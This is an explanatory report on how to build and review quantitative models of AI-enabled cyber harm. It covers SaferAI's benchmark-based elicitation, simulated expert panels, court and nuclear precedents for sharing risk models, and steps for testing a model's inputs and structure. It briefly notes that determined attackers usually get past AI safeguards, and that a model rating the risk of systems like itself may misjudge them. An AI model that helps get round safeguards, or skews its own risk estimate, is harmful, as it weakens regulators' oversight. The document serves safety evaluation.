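Nobody can directly observe how much an unreleased AI system would help criminals, so SaferAI relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It reviewed more than 20 and chose two. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions and records how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench tests whether an AI system can detect, exploit or repair real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.

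The experts receive descriptions of all the chosen tasks together and answer separately for each one. Each time, they assume that the task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and that the system can also solve every easier task. They estimate a factor, such as the chance that a criminal group with this system gets into a small company's network. Repeating the question with harder tasks links benchmark performance to risk, so SaferAI can look up an estimate when a new AI system gets its score.

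Real AI systems do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. BountyBench has no reliable difficulty scale, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks and asked an expert to check part of the ranking. The best agent with published results had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then added up ranks from the easiest task for as long as the total stayed below 113. Because 1 + 2 + ... + 14 = 105, it treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. The agent had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, plus three ranked much harder. The risk model therefore used estimates for a hypothetical agent instead of the real one.

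The benchmarks also cover some parts of an attack better than others. Neither tests how well an AI system can deceive people, so the experts have to extrapolate from hacking skill to phishing.

To collect the estimates, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. They worked on one scenario, in which a professional gang of about ten people attacks small companies with ransomware. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and revise them after learning what the others think. The name stands for its four stages:

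- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the model and the background evidence, then gives estimates and written reasons alone.
- **Discuss.** The experts meet to go over the points on which they differ most. In SaferAI's study, people with strong forecasting records led this discussion.
- **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
- **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second set.

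The experts do not have to agree. SaferAI's earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence.

For each estimate, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess. The expert then states how likely it is, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value. People asked for a range they are 90% sure of tend to make it too narrow, and choosing the range first is meant to reduce this overconfidence.

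The work is slow. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert gave up to 50 estimates per round, each with a range and reasons. SaferAI saved some effort by skipping factors whose baseline chance was already at least 85%. It still estimates that one scenario costs about $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

Some answers suggest that the experts struggled. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline and seems to have overlooked this. Another gave the same estimate for every difficulty level. SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group average, as people who took the disagreement seriously might. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were therefore about as confident when they disagreed with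 the group as when they agreed with it. They may still have been right, since the group could have been far from the truth.

In the invented example, suppose the experts' estimates average out as follows for attackers who have the AI system:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.20 | 0.25 |
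| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Successful attacks a year | 40 | about 87 |
| Expected damage a year | $80 million | about $174.2 million |

With AI there are 1,440 attempts, each with a 0.25 × 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.0605 chance of success. No factor rises by more than a quarter, but the total more than doubles. The uplift is $94.2 million a year. If the regulator's threshold is $100 million of uplift, the system passes by $5.8 million.

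### From separate estimates to a total

A single total doesn't show how unsure the experts were, so SaferAI turns each expert's range into a probability distribution. It uses the Beta distribution for probabilities, which stays between 0% and 100% and can be skewed in either direction.

For example, an expert might give a best guess of 20% and be 90% confident that the true value lies between 8% and 47%. A Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 9 fits those answers closely. It peaks at 20%, but its average is 3 ÷ (3 + 9) = 25%, because the range stretches further above the best guess than below it.

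For quantities such as damage, which have no natural upper limit, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a Beta distribution scaled to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*. If *m* is the most likely value, the average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6. Suppose the most likely damage per attack in the invented example is $2 million and the fitted curve runs from $1 million to $9 million, which makes the average $3 million. If the other factors stay the same, the expected uplift rises from $94.2 million to about $141 million, and the system fails. A developer who multiplies the most likely values and one who multiplies the averages can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a system passes, even when both use the same expert's answers.

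SaferAI combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the total. After many runs, the results show how often the harm would exceed any given amount, which is more useful to a regulator than the average alone.

Using one expert's estimates throughout each run preserves disagreements that mixing experts would hide. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles both the number of attacks and their chance of success, and another thinks it changes neither. Harm then either quadruples or stays the same, for an average multiplier of 2.5. If the computer instead picked an expert at random for each factor, half the runs would show harm doubling, which neither expert believes, and the average multiplier would fall to 2.25.

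### What the nine models found

In October 2025, SaferAI ran its models for the best AI systems of the time and for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The best systems raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical system raised it further. Much stronger systems have since appeared, so the first case no longer describes current AI.

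Amateur phishing showed the largest proportional increase at the 2025 level, but this result needs particular caution because neither benchmark tests phishing. AI raised the chance that an attack succeeds in seven scenarios, all except espionage and data theft with bought passwords. No single factor explained the increases in harm across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

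SaferAI divides an increase among the factors by comparing the logarithms of their growth, which add up because the factors are multiplied together. In the invented example, this method assigns about 29% of the increase to getting into the network, 23% each to the extra groups and the extra attempts, and 12% to each of the other two steps. A defender could use this breakdown to decide what to protect first.

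Similarly, in the real ransomware model, attackers without AI found gaining higher privileges a bigger obstacle than moving between machines, but the reverse was true with the AI of late 2025. This comparison is more reliable than the dollar totals, because a wrong guess about the number of criminals would change the total but not which step is the bigger obstacle.

Expected harm appeared to fall in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. SaferAI gives two reasons. The estimators thought AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. The change in ranges can make risk seem to fall even when nobody's best guess has changed. Suppose the baseline for a factor has a best guess of 20% and an average of 25%, as in the Beta example. If the estimate with AI has the same best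 guess but a symmetrical range, its average is 20%, a fifth lower than the baseline's. If this happened to four factors, the total would fall by 59%.

All nine models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, as if it had no safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. A developer could add a factor for how often attackers get past its safeguards. SaferAI left this factor out because determined attackers could usually get past them. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions and presents them as a starting point for criticism.

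### Simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI compared the two approaches on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps multiply. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each half as large, the total would be an eighth as large. SaferAI found the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten between the two groups. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system,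 which makes little sense if that system can do everything the weaker one can.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts against known answers. They gave a panel of five the benchmark scores of several AI agents, withheld one score, and asked the panel to estimate it. With the two strongest language models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 across three benchmarks, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. The average error was about 5 percentage points, against 12 to 20 for guessing the average. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber study, so this work is not fully independent of it.

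Those correlations are with benchmark results, not with human estimates or real harm. They also depended on the panels knowing which agents they were rating. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. The panels were good at comparing AI systems they had information about. SaferAI instead needs its simulated experts to judge how much a hypothetical system would help a criminal gang.

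The comparison with human panels is closer to that task. In SaferAI's earlier pilot, two groups of experts estimated the chance that criminals with AI could develop working malware. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one group by 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. A simulated panel can therefore resemble a human panel as closely as another human panel does, but this is a modest result because the human panels differed so much.

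Lorenz and Fritz also reran the ransomware study and found a mistake in the simulated answers. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. The written reasoning made the mistake easy to trace, and the rerun cost little. But the gap between the simulated and human answers was what drew attention to the problem, and eight of SaferAI's scenarios have no human answers to compare.

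Five simulated experts also provide less variety than five people. In the same study, different personas on one language model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by only 0.5 after they saw a summary of each other's views. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. A panel may therefore agree closely because its personas run on the same model, so Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty than disagreement between personas.

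Using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular in a more troubling way. In SaferAI's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score set the 2025 level on Cybench, and the same system then estimated how much AI at that level would help criminals. If it misjudges what systems like itself can do, the error carries into the risk estimate, and a second panel running on the same system would probably repeat it. Human estimates are only a partial check, because they are also guesses about quantities nobody has observed. Simulated experts are useful for finding ambiguous questions and rerunning estimates quickly, but a regulator shouldn't count them as independent evidence that an AI system is safe, especially when the developer's own system supplies the estimates.

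### Should experts estimate the total directly?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this decomposition improves the final estimate. In a public exchange with SaferAI's researchers, Roger suggested describing the AI system to experts in detail and asking them what yearly damage they expect. Roger guessed that their direct answers would be more accurate, especially when the experts know more about the system than just its benchmark scores.

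Roger mainly argues that a tidy model can leave out the considerations that matter most. If AI makes attacks more profitable, far more criminals may join in. If losses mount, companies may strengthen their defences and governments may intervene. Defenders may also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. An expert estimating the total can consider all of these effects, but a model that multiplies fixed factors includes only those that somebody has added.

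In the invented example, if higher profits attracted 180 criminal groups instead of 120, the uplift would be about $181 million, well over the $100 million threshold. If better defences instead brought the success rate back to 4%, the uplift would be about $35 million. Either change would affect the uplift more than most plausible corrections to the probabilities of individual steps.

The SaferAI researchers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to answer. They also argued that experts who estimate a total may be imagining different scenarios, which makes it hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what the question means. With narrow questions, the organisers can settle the meaning first and then see where the experts still differ. Unlike a single total, the model also shows which factors contribute most to the risk.

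Roger was unconvinced by one claim in this reply, that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every input but would still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the inputs fit together, and the organisers' choice of structure has hidden that disagreement. Roger did want experts to explain their estimates, with explicit calculations where useful, to make them easier to audit.

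Neither side has tested its view on AI risk. SaferAI's researchers cited a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities, which refers to three studies that favour breaking questions down, but they acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to models like theirs. The experts' preference for narrow questions is weaker evidence, because easier questions don't necessarily get more accurate answers. Narrow questions don't remove disagreement either, since the two human panels still differed by 16.6 points.

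Roger offered reasons rather than data, and admitted not knowing the field well. But SaferAI's own publications support part of the argument. Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that breaking a step into specific routes will miss some that an expert's overall judgement might cover. They also acknowledge that the models do not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although a higher chance would probably attract more attackers.

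Even if decomposition is no more accurate, it suits adversarial review better. A reviewer can make the number of criminal groups depend on profits and recalculate, which isn't possible when an expert gives only an estimate of "$150 million". But accuracy matters more for deciding whether harm exceeds a threshold, and Roger may be right.

Researchers can also use each approach to check the other. If the model in the invented example gives an uplift of $94 million and the same experts, asked directly, expect $250 million, the experts' reasons may show what the model leaves out. SaferAI's researchers say they would like to use direct estimates this way, but have so far lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

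## Handing the model over: who gets what, and in what form

A reviewer who wants to make the number of criminal groups depend on profits needs a copy of the model that they can edit and run. If the developer hands over only an equation printed in a report, or a file that readers can open but not change, reviewers can make much weaker challenges.

A reader can ask whether the factors in a printed equation make sense and, if the equation is short, redo the calculation. The invented ransomware example has six factors, so anyone with a calculator can change the chance of getting into the network from 25% to 30% and find that the uplift rises from $94.2 million to about $129 million. SaferAI's real ransomware model can't be recalculated by hand because its total comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The printed equation may also differ from what the computer calculated. If a programmer had accidentally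 applied one probability twice, the equation would still look right.

A read-only file shows the formulas, so a careful reader could find that mistake but couldn't correct it and see the new total. With an executable model, which recipients can change and rerun, they can do this. They can also run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing inputs to see how far the result moves.

### Eisai v NICE

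In 2008 the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether a company could respond fairly to a model that it could read but not run. The model belonged to NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE judges a drug largely by its cost per quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by the patient's quality of life. At the time it generally accepted drugs that cost up to about £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year and rarely recommended any above £30,000, so a modest change in a model's assumptions could decide whether patients got a treatment.

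Eisai sold the Alzheimer's drug Aricept. NICE had recommended drugs of this type for mild to moderately severe disease, but new guidance restricted them to moderately severe cases. A university team had built the cost-effectiveness model behind the guidance. NICE gave Eisai a read-only copy of the model and refused to supply a working one.

Casemine's summary of *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health* sets out both sides' arguments. Eisai said that it could not verify the model or run sensitivity analyses, and that companies' own models went out in executable form. NICE replied that the read-only copy was enough for informed comments and that checking the model's quality was NICE's own job. It added that the university had a right to confidentiality, that disclosure would take two to three extra months, and that only Eisai had asked.

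The court ruled for Eisai in *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008). Lord Justice Richards wrote that the refusal to release an executable copy put companies "at a significant disadvantage in challenging the reliability of the model". He thought a delay of two or three months mattered little in an already lengthy process. The court rejected the confidentiality argument because the government had commissioned and paid for the model, and the read-only copy already contained all the relevant information.

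The existing guidance stayed in place, but NICE had to send a working copy of the model to everyone it had consulted and give them 42 days to comment, as PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reported. According to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*, NICE then accepted that it must release executable models on request.

The ruling concerns a public body's duty to the people it consults, so it doesn't give regulators a right to AI developers' models. NICE already expected companies to submit their full models, and the dispute was about whether companies could have access to the model NICE used. But the court's reasoning about what a reader can do with each kind of file applies just as well to an AI regulator.

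A year later, the High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2009) dealt with a harder case. NICE's model for osteoporosis drugs predicted fractures with unpublished equations, which their owner, Professor John Kanis, had supplied in confidence. NICE withheld even a read-only copy of the model, because a reader could have worked out the equations from the results in the cells. The committee that made the recommendation hadn't seen the model either.

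Mr Justice Holman held that NICE must normally disclose the working model and its data. NICE could promise confidentiality only in exceptional cases, and even then it had to take all reasonable steps to get permission to disclose. Holman found that NICE had not taken those steps. Kanis had offered to meet NICE's chief executive to discuss terms, but NICE never arranged the meeting. Kanis later said that consultees could have the working model if they promised to keep the data confidential.

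Under the current rules in *Developing the guidance*, NICE provides executable models on request to organisations that have signed a confidentiality agreement. For medicines, NICE no longer uses the "academic in confidence" category that kept Kanis's equations secret, though outside data owners can still restrict release of their data. If someone challenges a claim of confidentiality, the owner must defend it publicly and with evidence, or NICE may treat the information as no longer confidential.

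NICE's *Principles for marking and redacting confidential information in technology appraisals* (2023) does not allow companies to redact clinical opinion, assumptions that lack empirical support, or the results of expert elicitation. A similar rule for AI would leave most of a risk model unredacted, because so many of its inputs are expert estimates.

### Two models of the same plant

American nuclear regulation relies less on exchanging files. Each operator has a detailed risk model of its own plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs separate Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which the Idaho National Laboratory maintains under contract. In about 2015 the NRC had 75 SPAR models, covering all 99 operating reactors. Their fault trees are less detailed than the operators', according to the NRC, but the models share a standard design, which makes it easier for staff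 to study several plants at once.

The operators would prefer to submit only their models' results, but the NRC refuses to rely on results it hasn't independently verified. To keep the SPAR models accurate, its staff compare them with the operators' models, either during quality reviews at the plants or using other information the operators supply. Some of this depends on operators volunteering information. In the presentation *PRA Counterpart Meeting*, NRC branch chief Zoulis (2021) asked them to do so and warned that outdated models could mean extra work later.

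The public sees much less. It can read general descriptions of SPAR and reports from a large NRC study of one reference plant. But the study describes the plant as it was in 2012, and the NRC changed some of the information the operator had volunteered, so an outsider couldn't use it to check the plant's current risk. It is unclear how much of an individual SPAR model the public can obtain.

In 2016 the NRC considered replacing its own SPAR models with the operators' models. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) reports that staff expected the switch to cost between $6.5 million and $16.9 million in 2019, against $5.4 million for keeping SPAR. For 2025 they expected between $4.9 million and $6.6 million, against $4.5 million. The NRC would also have had to work with at least four software packages.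 Operators were reluctant to share detailed costs, so staff estimated their labour costs from public data. The NRC dropped the idea because of these preliminary figures and the industry's lack of interest. Staff never finished the cost analysis, but the inspector general found the objections credible.

Even with a second model, the two sides still have to compare inputs to settle a disagreement. The inspector general notes that differences between the NRC's assessments and the operators' come largely from input assumptions and what each side includes, and much less from the models themselves.

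An AI regulator would struggle to copy SPAR soon because it has no comparable record of equipment failures and few specialists to hire. It could start with the developer's working model and build a small independent one only for risks close to a threshold. Some participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues favoured a similar division of work, in which developers build the basic risk models and outside evaluators challenge or extend them with independent information. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation that helps a developer with its model should not later audit it.

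### What the package should contain

A working file lets a reviewer change 25% to 30%, but it doesn't show which figure has better support. For that, the reviewer needs the records behind the file as well. A package for an AI risk model could contain:

- The working file, unlocked, with instructions for reproducing the headline result exactly. If the model uses random draws, these include the number of draws and the seed, the starting value that makes the computer repeat the same ones.
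- The data or elicitation records: the wording of each question, the briefing, and every expert's estimates and reasons from both rounds. For simulated experts, the developer should add the prompts and the exact version of the language model. Without such records, Lorenz and Fritz could not have traced the error about ransom payments to the wording of a question.
- An assumption register, which lists every assumption with its source, its confidence and what would overturn it.
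- A version history that gives the date, author and reason for each change, and its effect on the total.
- A rule for proposing edits.

The workshop participants wanted a register so that a model's maintainers could quickly find the assumptions that new evidence puts in doubt. Here is an entry for the ransomware example's assumption that initial access succeeds 25% of the time. Its details are also invented.

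| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Attackers who use the AI system get into the target's network in 25% of attempts (20% without it) |
| Scope | Ransomware attacks by criminal groups with full access to the system; defences stay as they are |
| Source | Average of second-round estimates by eight cybersecurity experts, which ranged from 21% to 34% |
| Confidence | Low: nobody has measured this rate, and the experts extrapolated from hacking tests that don't cover phishing |
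| Effect on the result | Each percentage point changes the uplift by about $7 million; the uplift reaches the $100 million threshold at 25.8% |
| Linked assumptions | Chances of gaining administrator rights (55%) and encrypting files (44%); a more capable AI system would probably raise all three |
| What would overturn it | A trial with human testers whose margin of error excludes 25%; incident data that point to a different rate; a new version of the AI system with better hacking scores |
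| Responsible person and version | Lead modeller; version 1.3 |

The line on the effect shows that an error of less than one percentage point would turn a pass into a failure. Measuring the success rate that precisely would take roughly 10,000 attempts, so the regulator can tell before paying for a trial that no realistic one is likely to settle whether the system passes. The regulator would do better to ask for a larger safety margin.

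The rule for edits should prevent objections from getting lost in correspondence. A reviewer could return a copy of the file with each change marked separately, with its reason and its effect on the total. The developer would then have a fixed time to accept each change or reject it in writing, and both versions would stay on file.

Drug appraisal offers precedents. NICE has sold companies a service that checks a model before submission and returns an executable copy with proposed corrections. In its formal appraisals, the committee can receive the company's model and versions containing the outside assessors' alternative scenarios.

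### Spreadsheets and tools for shared modelling

Most reviewers can already open a spreadsheet, which is a strong argument for using one. But readers can learn little from a formula such as "=C14*F7", and anyone comparing two versions may have to search hundreds of cells for one changed number. Simulation often needs an add-on or custom code.

Squiggle is a free and open-source language for probabilistic estimates, in which models are written as text. A modeller can name a variable "attempts per group" and give it the value "8 to 16", which Squiggle treats as a probability distribution. Changes are easy to spot in a text file, and comments can explain each variable. Squiggle's online platform, Squiggle Hub, keeps a revision history and allows private models.

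Reviewers need to check the settings, though. The platform launched with a default of 1,000 random draws, which is too few to model rare disasters reliably. About 90% of simulations that size would contain no example of a 1-in-10,000 event.

Analytica, a commercial program, displays a model as a diagram of linked variables, and users can open any variable to see its formula. This suits officials who want to follow the model's structure without reading code, but everyone who edits the model needs compatible software.

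*Growing the Topos tech team* (Topos Institute, 2025) describes CatColab, then at an early alpha stage, as an environment where several people can edit a formal model at the same time. By June 2026, according to *CatColab v0.6* (Topos Institute, 2026), users could join models of every type it supports by sharing variables. One team could model how criminals adopt AI, another could model how companies improve their defences, and they could connect the two models through the number of successful attacks. The supported types include stock-flow diagrams, which can represent the feedback between attack and defence that a standard Bayesian network leaves out.

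For now, CatColab is better suited to working out a model's structure than to handling a confidential submission. Its project page warns users not to store anything critical or sensitive in the tool. For most submissions, a well-organised spreadsheet or a text-based model that the regulator can run on its own computers is safer.

### What to withhold, and from whom

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a model secret. A detailed account of an attack might help someone carry it out. The workshop paper compares this with the disclosure of software flaws, where publication can help defenders prepare but too much detail helps attackers. The workshop's participants therefore supported tiered disclosure, in which a recipient's security clearance or legal role determines how much detail they see.

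They also suggested that developers could share a model's structure more widely than its parameter values, because the values may be more sensitive and less useful in other settings. This works well for cyberattacks, since MITRE ATT&CK already publishes the usual steps, but less well for biological weapons, where the list of steps may itself be the dangerous part. An outsider who sees only the structure can notice a missing path to harm but can't tell whether the developer has skewed the values, so somebody independent still has to see them.

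Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold a model from a regulator than from competitors or the public, because the risk is lower. Nuclear operators feared that their calculation methods would leak if the NRC held their models, but NRC managers didn't consider the problem insurmountable and pointed out that the agency regularly handles proprietary information.

Hiding one cell may not protect it, as NICE found with Kanis's equations. If the developer in the ransomware example published the $174.2 million total and every input except the 25%, anyone could recover the missing figure by division.

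NICE has a neat solution for secret drug prices. Each company's model must include a field where the user can enter any discount from 0 to 100%. The company can test the whole range without learning a rival's discount, while the outside assessors run the model with the real one. When NICE can't publish the exact result, it announces whether it falls above or below the relevant threshold. An AI developer could do the same with the share of attackers who get past its safeguards. Under such a scheme, the tiers might look like this:

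| Recipient | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Regulator and its appointed reviewers | Full working model, real values, elicitation records, register and version history |
| Outside experts who sign a confidentiality agreement | Working model with adjustable fields in place of the most sensitive values, and most of the register |
| Public | Outline of the structure, the main assumptions that are safe to publish, and whether the result exceeds the threshold |

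The middle tier matters because a regulator's own reviewers may miss the same errors it does. Members of this tier also need the model file early enough to influence the decision. NICE's 2023 guidance let outside organisations request the redacted model after the committee had met and produced draft guidance, or earlier if the appraisal included a separate technical discussion. Wider publication may let companies tune their behaviour to the model, a risk American bank regulators have debated for their stress-test models.

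Liability gives developers a reason to leave a risk out of the model. If a company writes down an expected $94 million of additional criminal damage, victims' lawyers can quote that estimate. The workshop participants raised the same worry about evaluators and government bodies that disclose a danger before anyone has a remedy. They proposed safe harbours, which legally protect people who report risks in good faith.

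If legal protection for disclosures also covered the harm itself, a developer could escape responsibility for a dangerous release by disclosing the danger. A narrower rule could stop courts from treating an honest estimate as an admission of fault, while leaving the developer liable for careless safeguards and for deliberately hiding a scenario. Workshop participants also wanted a trusted body outside both government and industry to handle shared reports. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the workshop paper describes as a response to companies' reluctance to give data directly to regulators.

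## How a reviewer tests a risk model

A reviewer who has the working file and the records behind it can test the model in seven steps:

1. Rerun the file and reproduce its headline result.
2. Trace each input to its source.
3. Find the inputs that drive the result.
4. Test the model's structure.
5. Search for other reasons why the result might be wrong.
6. Build a rival model.
7. Return the edits as a new version, with the result of each.

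The invented ransomware example is small enough to take through all seven. Its developer expects 1,440 attempts a year by criminals who have the AI system. An attempt succeeds if the attacker gets into the network (a 0.25 chance), gains administrator rights (0.55) and encrypts the files (0.44). Each success costs $2 million, so the expected harm is $174.2 million a year. The harm without AI is $80 million, so the uplift is $94.2 million, just under the regulator's $100 million threshold.

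### Rerunning the file and tracing its inputs

The reviewer first runs the file unchanged. If the uplift is not $94.2 million, the developer has sent the wrong file or described it wrongly, and the review should stop until someone finds out which.

The reviewer then tries a few extreme values to help catch programming mistakes. If every with-AI value is set equal to its without-AI value, the uplift should be exactly zero. If the chance of getting into the network is set to zero in both columns, the harm should be zero in both. A file that fails either test has a faulty formula, however good its inputs are.

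The reviewer then checks the inputs. The assumption register lists eight experts' second-round estimates as the source of the 0.25, and the elicitation records include what those experts read before they answered. Suppose their briefing gave the hacking scores of an earlier version of the AI system. The reviewer asks them again with the scores of the version due for release, and their average rises to 0.30. This change alone raises the uplift to $129.1 million, and the system fails. It would have failed at any value above about 0.258. The register links this input to the two later steps, so $129.1 million may still be too low.

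Genuine evidence can add little to a reviewer's confidence in a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes measures that compare confidence before and after the evidence arrives, the simplest of which is subtraction. If a reviewer was 60% confident that the chance of getting in is below 0.258 before reading a trial report, and 63% confident afterwards, the trial added only three percentage points. Further evidence adds most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. A second panel of experts who read the same briefing would therefore add little, while insurers' incident reports that pointed to the same figure would add more.

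Reviewers can't check the model's total against a record of AI catastrophes, but they can check a single input with a trial. Jackson and colleagues suggest using uplift studies, which measure how much better novices do at a task with the AI system. They would compare a study's result with the model's estimate before adding that result to the model, after which the study is no longer an independent check.

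### Finding the inputs that drive the result

In a model that multiplies its factors, a 10% rise in the number of criminal groups, in the attempts each makes or in any of the three chances has the same effect, an extra $17.4 million. Equal percentage changes therefore can't show which of these inputs deserves attention. What differs is how wrong each could be. A more useful sensitivity analysis moves each input across its plausible range and leaves the others alone. The ranges here are invented too:

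| Input with AI | Developer's value | Plausible range | Resulting uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 120 | 100 to 180 | $65 million to $181 million |
| Getting into the network | 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.34 | $66 million to $157 million |
| Damage per success (same without AI) | $2 million | $1.5 million to $3 million | $71 million to $141 million |
| Attempts per group | 12 | 10 to 14 | $65 million to $123 million |
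| Gaining administrator rights | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 | $78 million to $110 million |
| Encrypting the files | 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.48 | $78 million to $110 million |

All six ranges cross $100 million, so the pass depends on every input. The number of criminal groups affects the result most, so better evidence on it would help more than better evidence on encryption. The reviewer could have stopped worrying about any input that kept the uplift near $94 million across its whole range.

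Changing one input at a time can miss combinations of changes that make the system fail. If the reviewer raises any one of the three chances by 2% of its value, the uplift is $97.7 million and the system still passes. Raising all three by 2% brings the uplift to $104.9 million, and the system fails.

Changing several inputs together also makes it harder to say how much each change matters. Suppose the reviewer thinks there are 180 criminal groups and a 0.30 chance of getting in. These values give an uplift of $233.6 million, which is $139.4 million above the developer's figure. Changing the chance of getting in adds $34.8 million if the reviewer does it first, but $52.3 million if the reviewer does it after changing the number of groups, because there are then more attempts for it to affect.

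Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging an input's contribution over every order in which the changes could be made. Here the chance of getting in accounts for $43.6 million of the gap and the number of groups for $95.8 million, which add up to the full $139.4 million. Unlike the logarithms that SaferAI uses to divide up an increase, this method also works for models that do more than multiply. Ten inputs have about 3.6 million orders, but a computer needs to run the model on only 1,024 combinations of old and new values to cover them.

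Jackson and colleagues also propose using Shapley values to test the model. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent. It could still be wrong, because a model that leaves out defenders' responses might produce the same ranking every time, and the test would not detect the omission.

### Testing the structure

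The developer's calculation treats all companies as alike. Suppose instead that half the targets have weak defences and half have strong ones:

| Targets | Getting in | Administrator rights | Encrypting files | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with AI | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.224 |
| Strong, with AI | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.0054 |
| **Average, with AI** | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.1147 |
| Weak, without AI | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.144 |
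| Strong, without AI | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| **Average, without AI** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.074 |

The average chance of success at each step is unchanged, but the average chance of completing all three has nearly doubled. There are now about 165 successful attacks a year with AI and 74 without it. The uplift is about $182 million.

The steps are no longer independent, because an attacker who gets in has probably entered a weak company's network, where the later steps are easier. Four in five of the networks that attackers enter with AI belong to weak companies, so an attacker who gets in has a 0.70 chance of gaining administrator rights, compared with 0.55 at an average company.

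The reviewer now has to go back to the elicitation records, because an expert could read "the chance of gaining administrator rights" in two ways. If the experts were thinking of attackers who had already got in, and allowed for most of them being inside weak companies, the 0.55 already includes this effect and the developer was right to multiply. If they pictured a typical company, the 0.55 doesn't include it.

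The developer can also reasonably reply that splitting the companies raises the number of successful attacks without AI from 40 to 74, which it may be possible to check against real counts. If police and insurers' records suggest about 40, the reviewer's version is wrong about the present. Scaling both of its totals down by the same proportion, so that it gives 40 attacks without AI, brings the uplift to $98.6 million. The objection therefore nearly doubles the uplift if there are really about 74 attacks, but barely changes it if there are about 40.

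All models simplify, so finding a false assumption isn't enough to reject a model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for useful simplifications, and ask whether each is true enough for the decision at hand. Treating all companies as alike would be true enough with a threshold of $500 million, because the system passes in every version, but with a threshold of $100 million the developer has to defend that simplification.

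### Searching for defeaters

The objection about weak and strong companies is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim or an inference in a safety argument might be false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish three types, and the ransomware model could face all of them:

- **Rebutting defeaters** contradict a claim directly. Insurers might report that criminals with similar AI systems already get in 32% of the time.
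- **Undermining defeaters** attack the evidence. The experts extrapolated from hacking tests that don't cover phishing.
- **Undercutting defeaters** attack the step from the evidence to the claim. Each chance may be right for an average company, yet multiplying them gives the wrong total.

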